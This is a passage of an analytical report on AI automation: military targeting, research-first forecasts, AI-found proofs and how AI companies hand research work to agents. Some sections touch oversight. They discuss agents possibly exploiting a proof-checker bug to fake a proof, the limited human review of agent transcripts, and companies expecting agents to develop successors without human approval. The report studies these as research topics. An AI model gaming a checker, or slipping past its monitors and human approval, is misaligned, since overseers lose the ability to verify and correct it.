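This accurately describes where AI performs well, but armies have not adopted it in that order. In 2026 the US military relied heavily on AI for targeting, which the table marks as a special risk, while Pentagon administration, the safest place to start, had barely changed. Armies seem to have first automated the tasks where delay did the most harm, such as targeting a missile launcher that could drive away within the hour, even if mistakes there were also harmful. Administrative delays, such as a late memo, seldom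 do much harm.

The war in Iran offers a rough test of the argument about command. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted in 2020 that wars fought with AI could drag on without a clear result, partly because an enemy who is losing under one set of rules will change them. O'Connor writes that by July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly used up their list of targets. Iran was still striking US forces and oil tankers in November. Cooper has also said that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days, by weakening Iran's ability to project power. Both accounts could be accurate, since the United States could have weakened Iran's forces without ending the fighting. Finding more targets doesn't help commanders decide which of those results to judge the war by, because that depends on their aims.

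One war is weak evidence, though. The United States also fought long, indecisive wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan without anything like Maven, so AI may have made little difference to the outcome.

### Data from the battlefield

Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that war supplies too little data now looks too broad. Lindsay defended it in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that commercial AI depends on plentiful data, frequent practice and stable institutions, while war is rare, confusing and lawless. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when people fix it while it is in use. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to fix their code, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

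Parnas's argument still seems strong for a system that has to work the first time. It is much weaker for the war in Ukraine, where robots completed more than 1,000 supply and evacuation missions a day in November. Developers there can see what went wrong and soon send out a corrected version. Driving, flying and recognising vehicles now offer the frequent practice that Lindsay thought war lacked, and we should expect AI to improve at them quickly. The decision to attack Iran, by contrast, produced one result, which people still dispute nine months later. Strategy therefore still lacks data, although the shortage has largely disappeared for some lower-level military tasks.

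It is also unclear whether the judgement that becomes more valuable has to be human. M.L.R. Smith, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, accepts that judgement differs from the ability to gather and reason from information, but he deliberately defines strategy in a way that doesn't require a person. He leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise judgement itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument doesn't settle this, because cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable whether a human or an AI supplies it.

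### Who draws up the options

The most troubling objection is that commanders could keep the final decision and still lose most of their influence over it. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises Elise Annett and James Giordano as arguing that AI systems determine which data are "viable and valuable" and which options reach a commander. Much of the choice may then be made before the commander sees anything, even if the commander avoids the well-known tendency to trust a machine's advice too much.

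This effect could be large. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, and if the software shows only the three it ranks highest, it has filtered out 99% of them. Its ranking might favour speed or low fuel use over keeping a neighbouring country out of the war. Choosing among the remaining three is still a real decision, but a fairly small one.

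Human staffs filter options too, and commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to mention. The crews in DASH 2 produced three plans in 16 minutes, so they never considered most other possibilities. A commander who sees three good plans out of 300 may well have a better choice than one who sees the only three that anyone had time to write.

Much depends on whether the commander can question the ranking. Staff officers can explain why they dropped a plan, and a commander who has worked with them for a year knows what they tend to overlook. Software could also help a commander question its ranking, for example by showing how the top three plans would change if avoiding civilian deaths counted for more. But this takes time, and armies are buying these systems to save time. A general planning a second front can spend a week asking for alternatives, but an officer approving a strike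 often has too little time to ask.

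## Will research and development be automated before most other work?

AI will probably take over research on AI itself before most other work, and it has already made a lot of progress in pure mathematics. Research that needs a laboratory, a clinic or a test site will probably be automated later than most office work, because AI can't speed up the physical steps much. Much of the dispute over whether research comes first arises because people have different kinds of research in mind.

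### The case for ordinary jobs first

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all named faster science as one of the main benefits of AI. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues instead that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs, and will take over a large share of those jobs before it can take over research completely.

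The argument about value starts from research's share of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year. Company research and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth in total. About half came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods.

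Epoch AI also estimates that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more research does. Replacing all labour would therefore be worth far more than replacing all researchers. But a limited supply of AI workers might be more useful in research. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff, so adding 1% to all labour costs 20 times as much but raises output only five times as much. Per dollar, extra researchers would raise output by up to four times as much as extra labour in general, or somewhat less after accounting for the contribution of laboratories and equipment. A company might still prefer to sell AI for office work, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

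Epoch AI argues that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it could do most other jobs as well. A US job database lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and Epoch AI judges that only six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, and the most important task is handling toxic materials safely. An AI that could do the whole job would need something like hands and the ability to run long projects and work with colleagues.

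Some items on this list hold up better today than others. Preparing tissue samples and using an electron microscope still require a person to be physically present. Planning and directing a study also failed the test, presumably because it takes a long, coordinated effort, but AI agents can now handle much longer projects than they could in early 2025.

AI research could be an exception to the whole argument, because it produces better AI researchers. Epoch AI thinks this feedback loop would probably fizzle out, since researchers also need experiments, which require computing power. It draws a comparison with US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 0.7. If that figure held for AI research and costs were split evenly between thinking and experiments, then by the weak-links formula even unlimited thinking would make progress only about five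 times faster. At an elasticity of 0.9, the limit would be about 500 times. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so the comparison is a reason for caution but can't rule the loop out.

The essay adds that earlier automation of programming and laboratory work produced no explosion of discovery. That evidence is weaker now because those tools could do much less than the agents of 2026.

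### What developers and governments aim at

AI's progress in a field depends partly on how hard developers try, and AI companies have several reasons to try hardest to automate their own research. One reason is that their researchers are highly paid. Suppose an AI worker uses $300,000 worth of computing a year. Nobody would use it to replace a customs clerk who earns $50,000, but an AI company would use it to replace a researcher who costs $1 million. If the first capable AI workers are expensive and scarce, they will go to the best-paid fields.

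Mistakes also usually do less harm in research than in other jobs. A team can try 100 ideas and keep the one that works, so it can use an AI that is often wrong but occasionally brilliant. A hospital can't use such an AI for operations, because its mistakes would harm patients. The law also requires a qualified person for many medical and legal tasks, but hardly any rules reserve AI research for people.

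Competition between states also pushes towards automating research and development early, even if Epoch AI is right about where most of the money is. Automating shops would probably raise a country's income more than automating the design of jammers and chips, but it would do less for the country's power over its rivals.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, concludes that AI may well take over AI research before most other work. The paper notes that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies understand their own work better than any other industry's and have better data on it. Extrapolating recent trends, the paper tentatively suggests that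 by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months.

Some of the paper's many authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They know more about the subject than almost anyone, but their employers benefit when investors believe that automated research is near.

Routine office work, such as handling customs forms, is also digital, easy to check and well documented, so most of the same reasons suggest that AI will take it over early too. They are much stronger reasons to expect AI research to be automated before physical or loosely defined work than before clerical work. They are also much weaker for other sciences. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helped, while progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

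### From software to chips to factories

Researchers at Forethought, which earlier supplied the main research-first scenario, describe three feedback loops, each slower than the one before. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to build and run AI, and a company can run the improved version almost immediately on the chips it already owns. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories then have to make. In the production loop, AI and robots build more factories, power stations and robots, which provide more computing power.

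Chan and colleagues model the software loop with an equation that economists use for research in general:

growth in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research effort, so E rises in step with A. The percentage growth rate of A then varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

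Estimates from past AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.9 instead, progress would gradually slow, with each doubling taking about 8% longer than the last.

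The data can't rule out the second outcome, in which the loop fades. The estimates cover three areas of AI research, and in two of them the range of plausible values includes that outcome. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. The equation leaves out computing power and data, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would hold back the loop.

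The other two loops depend on manufacturing and construction, which take years. Suppose AI took over AI research in early 2028 and immediately designed a much better chip factory. If the factory took three years to build, it would open in 2031. People would do much of the building, perhaps under AI's direction, because factories would first have to make the robots that could replace them. Physical labour would then be the last of the three to change. AI would design the shipping firm's hulls while people still loaded most of its containers.

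Forethought and Epoch AI both expect broad automation eventually. Epoch AI expects that once AI researchers run short of computing power, they can speed up again only if AI spreads through the chip industry and the many industries that supply it. The two disagree mainly about how far the software loop would go before it depended on that spread, and the answer depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

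### Why proof came before plumbing

Mathematics is the first field of research in which AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a known estimate.

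The Riemann proof was one of many recent results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he also announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI had released more than 370 other results in October, most of which its model produced from a single prompt.

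Mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, although written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic.

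This works without anyone having to trust the AI, because every Lean proof must pass through the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The kernel could contain a bug, so people also run proofs through independently written checkers. In 2026 AI became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid the work of a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker that is formally proved correct.

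Plumbing is as easy to check as a proof, since a plumber can turn on the water and look for leaks, so easy checking can't fully explain why AI could do proofs first. The larger difference is the harm a failed attempt does. A failed proof wastes some computing time, so AI can try thousands of approaches at once and keep whatever passes, whereas a failed repair can flood the kitchen. A robot plumber would also have to reach behind an unfamiliar sink and loosen a corroded nut, which takes the sort of perception and movement that, according to Moravec's paradox, is hard for machines.

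Mathematicians had also written down their questions in advance. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated precisely in Lean, and it was so famous that nobody needed good judgement to see that it was worth proving. When a householder tells a plumber that the water smells odd, the plumber still has to work out what the problem is.

People still made important choices in the largest of these results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began the search in an easier setting, then moved it to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the work, which took months. OpenAI's single-prompt results suggest that many other problems need much less guidance, though people still chose the problems.

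Research projects don't usually end with a proof that nobody understands. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years. Mathematicians value a proof partly because its methods help with other problems, and the four checks don't test whether these methods do. AI has therefore done the part of the work that a computer can check, but much of the explaining still has to be done.

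AI has proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics while most offices still have most of their staff. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's predicted order if that order is read as a simple rule that ordinary jobs come first. However, the essay listed theorem proving as abstract reasoning, which it predicted AI would do well. It argued that most researchers spend much of their time on other things, and mathematicians are an exception. The results show that one kind of research can be automated very early, but they are weak evidence about when AI could do the work of the medical scientist with the toxic samples.

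### What this means for laboratories

Experimental science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because researchers have to run physical tests to find out what a cell or an alloy does. AI can still speed it up by choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests possible drugs one at a time, each test takes three months, and 1 drug in 20 works. Finding one that works will take 20 tests on average, or five years. The tests would still take that long if AI did all the reading and paperwork instantly. But if AI also chose drugs well enough that 1 in 5 worked, the laboratory would need only five tests on average, or 15 months.

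That would be a fourfold gain without any robots. It would come from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and AI would have to learn that skill from results that arrive every three months. It can also learn from published papers, but these leave out many failed experiments, which a laboratory often needs to know about before it starts.

The last steps would probably remain slow for longer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one by one. Medical research is therefore likely to change unevenly. AI could be choosing questions and analysing data while technicians still handle samples and patients still spend years in trials.

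### A forecast that moves from coding to research taste

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public model of how AI might take over AI research. It has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of an AI company's coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and people are no longer needed for AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, and then much better.

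Research taste matters more as the process continues. Once a company has more experiments ready than it has computing power to run, faster coding helps less and less (another case of Amdahl's law), but better taste still gets more out of each experiment. Whether the last stage takes months or stalls depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

We can't use the model to judge whether AI research will be automated before other work, because that order is one of its assumptions. Its estimates of AI's general abilities are rough and based on AI's research abilities, and it leaves out hardware research, hardware production and the automation of the wider economy. Its dates are more useful as estimates of when AI research will be automated.

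Those dates have moved a great deal in a year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI does all coding | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI does all coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AI does all coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

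The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the coding dates forward by about a year and a half. By August the group had also found a simpler way to make the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assume that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain would double every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could do all the coding. This gives

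5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the starting point, which is hard to measure. METR had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

The group changed its forecast abruptly in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All of the forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless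 companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

On this forecast, AI would become able to do all other desk work soon after it could do AI research, perhaps within months. Other industries would probably take much longer to start using it. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes, whereas a shipping firm would have to buy the model, connect it to the firm's records and persuade its insurers to accept it.

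The 2027 date warrants caution. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, attributing the same 80% share to AI would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, but more than one relied on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Still, an estimate based on how fast AI companies are moving seems more informative than one based on test scores alone.

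### What larger panels expect

Other experts have given much later dates. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. The survey is now mainly of historical interest.

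The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more careful survey, from April and May, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). They forecast whether and when AI would be able to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, doing at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put only a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, far less than Lifland and colleagues put on the next 13 months.

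The panel has tended to underestimate how quickly AI would progress. Its median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a similar miss in late 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a model did so soon after that survey ended, although the set had only 15 problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within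 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

This record suggests that the panel's dates are probably too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Coding tests measure a skill that AI companies work on intensively and can check easily. The panel's question covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last one to be automated. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 but not to meet the panel's definition until 2050, without contradiction, if they thought AI would keep struggling with work such as settling labour disputes or deciding which markets a company should leave.

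## Which parts of AI research have AI companies already handed to AI?

AI companies have handed AI most of their hands-on research work, such as writing code and running experiments, and most of the work of checking what AI agents do. People still choose the main research questions and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. AI is therefore taking over execution before strategy at these companies, as the three-stage order predicts. But this division of work is changing. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem.

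AI companies are the best-measured example of the order in which AI takes over tasks, because they publish detailed figures about their own work and an outside evaluator has spent weeks inside one of them. But their work is almost entirely digital, their staff know the tools unusually well, and they get new models before their customers do, so they are a better guide to that order than to how soon other employers will follow.

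### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the handoff of AI research into three parts. Execution includes writing research code, producing and filtering the data that models learn from, and grading models' answers during training. In review, AI agents check other agents' work for mistakes and harmful behaviour. Decision-making covers setting the direction of research and authorizing work.

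Each part of AI research that a company hands to AI gives it a stronger reason to hand over the next, because the work still done by people then takes up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law). Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. Without those waits, the same work could finish up to five times as fast.

AI companies have handed over more of the execution, such as writing code, than any other part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude's share was above 90% by November. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

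With so many agents, people can't do much of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 people working full time. Reading everything, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate at 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, would take at least 200,000 people.

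People remained more involved in checking the quality of code. Anthropic described human code review as a new bottleneck in its research, and an AI reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website and missed the rest. People had missed all of those bugs, so the AI is a useful addition to human review.

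Decision-making is the part of AI research that companies have handed to AI the least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a division of labour similar to Anthropic's, in which people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### What it means for AI to lead

The most striking figure in the Apollo report is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The word has a specific meaning. It comes from a scale of automation levels that the research organisation Epoch AI proposed, which runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works entirely by itself:

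| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 3: AI collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | Make the choices and put the pieces together |
| 4: AI leads | Most of the task from start to finish | Make a high-level request, supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: Fully autonomous | The whole task | Nothing |

More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at level 3 or above in August, so roughly two-thirds of it was at level 3, where people still make the choices along the way. None of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

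*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

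This method covers far more work than a survey could, but it relies on Claude to assess its own contribution. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor figures like these. Until then, the trend is probably more reliable than the exact level, as long as Claude judges the same way each time.

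Even the trend may exaggerate how suddenly AI improved. A task counts towards the 26% only once it moves from level 3 to level 4. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved them all past it within a few months. The rise still matters to the company, because a researcher who only approves the result can supervise more work than one who directs every step.

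Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important high-level decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The definition of level 4 doesn't support this, since people still make the request and approve the result. Deployment decisions also take up a tiny share of working time, so AI could lead 95% of the work without making any of them.

Pistillo and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that an average can hide near-full automation in one area. Suppose a company has ten lines of research. AI leads every task in one of them, such as making models run faster, while people stay closely involved in the other nine. The company would report that AI leads about a tenth of its research, and outsiders would not learn that one line already runs with almost no human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a separate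 level for each category of task.

### Agent workdays and finished tasks

In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI-agent work for every human workday, up from 3.1 two months earlier. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they achieve.

A single project can also distort the ratio. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem. If they all worked throughout, they did 110,000 eight-hour workdays, as many as 1,000 people would work in five months. The result was remarkable, but it would be odd to count the project as 110,000 days of ordinary research.

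Success rates are better evidence of what OpenAI can hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Both kinds of task are execution work, so AI's progress is very uneven even within the first part of the handoff.

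OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because an agent can be able to do something without doing it reliably. A researcher might start the same task three times, throw away two attempts and correct the third. AI would then have written nearly all of the code, but the researcher would still have been needed to check it. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies are close to fully handing off execution, which seems right for writing code but premature for making sure that it works.

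Even so, OpenAI finds agents worth paying for. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost nearly $6 million over a year of 250 working days, which hardly any office job could justify.

Agents do best when someone has fixed both the goal and the way to score it. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI as much as possible without breaking the program. Claude made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But the comparison with a person is fair, because both start with the same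 program.

### How much faster is the research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have still more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

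METR has since tried to measure the rate of progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

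That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the headline result.

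Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for the acceleration in research. METR thought AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

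Readers can't check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the matter.

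In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have passed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

AI's measured effect at Anthropic is smaller when the measure is closer to research results. Its engineers added eight times as much code, its researchers estimated in March that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, and its models improved about twice as fast. We would expect something like this if writing code is only part of research and experiments still have to wait for computing power. Even the figure for model improvement mainly reflects well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether AI has become good at choosing what to work on.

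### Who sets direction and who gives approval

The best evidence on direction-setting from inside a company is a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. It tested whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. At worst, the strong model would do no better than its supervisor, and at best as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these outcomes in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

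The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Both choices mattered a great deal, because the score let the agents see at once whether an idea had worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The score couldn't measure the agents' ability to judge whether a method that works on small models will work on large ones, which is part of research taste.

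*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a similar division of work between people and AI at a much smaller developer, China's Zhongguancun Academy, where a team trained a small language model with agents involved at every stage. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more independent in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which still depended more on people's judgement.

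Nine people's ratings of their own project are limited evidence, but they make it less likely that the pattern is specific to Anthropic and OpenAI. "Deployment" here means the technical work of getting a model running, which is execution. Deciding whether to release the model to the public is authorization, and agents could do all the deployment work without having any say in that decision.

Authorization has changed least. Senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still decide whether to start a very large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues note that it is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leaving to humans. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Human approval would be a weaker check if people mostly approved whatever the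 agents proposed.

According to the report, AI companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, after which agents would develop their successors without human direction or approval. OpenAI's stated aim is the more modest one of having an automated researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. Such a system could carry out all of the research and set much of its direction, but under the report's definition the handoff would be incomplete as long as people kept the authority to stop it.

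### Testing research taste

Anthropic's project didn't measure taste separately from execution, because the agents both chose the experiments and ran them. Researchers have tried to test taste by itself since at least 2025, when one group introduced the TastyBench benchmark. Two tests from 2026 give different impressions of how AI compares with people.

In the less flattering study, Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to test defences against attacks nobody has seen before. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

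Before discussion, two expert researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68%, counting only preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Some of the early disagreement had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal.

The final test contains the 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model scored close enough to 50% that it might have been guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

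Part of the gap arises because the models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although Baig and colleagues had told both the models and the researchers not to focus on this. This tendency might be easy to correct. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same one, the models' average score on them rose by 17 percentage points.

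Anthropic's second test, described in *When AI builds itself*, used 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, for example while trying to work out why a training run kept crashing. Various models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

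Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so a model could win with a fairly ordinary suggestion. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the rates from the two tests are typical of weak and strong moves, AI would beat the researcher half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's moves were wrong turns, and few good researchers are wrong that often. Even if a model shouldn't run the session, it could still be very useful for suggesting alternatives when the session is going badly.

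### Why the tests disagree

The two tests reward different things:

| Test | What the AI chooses | What counts as right | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | The better of two research proposals | A confident researcher's preference | 60%, against 77% for other researchers |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The next move in a research session | The verdict of an AI that knows how the session ended | 64% against weak human moves, about 20% against strong ones |

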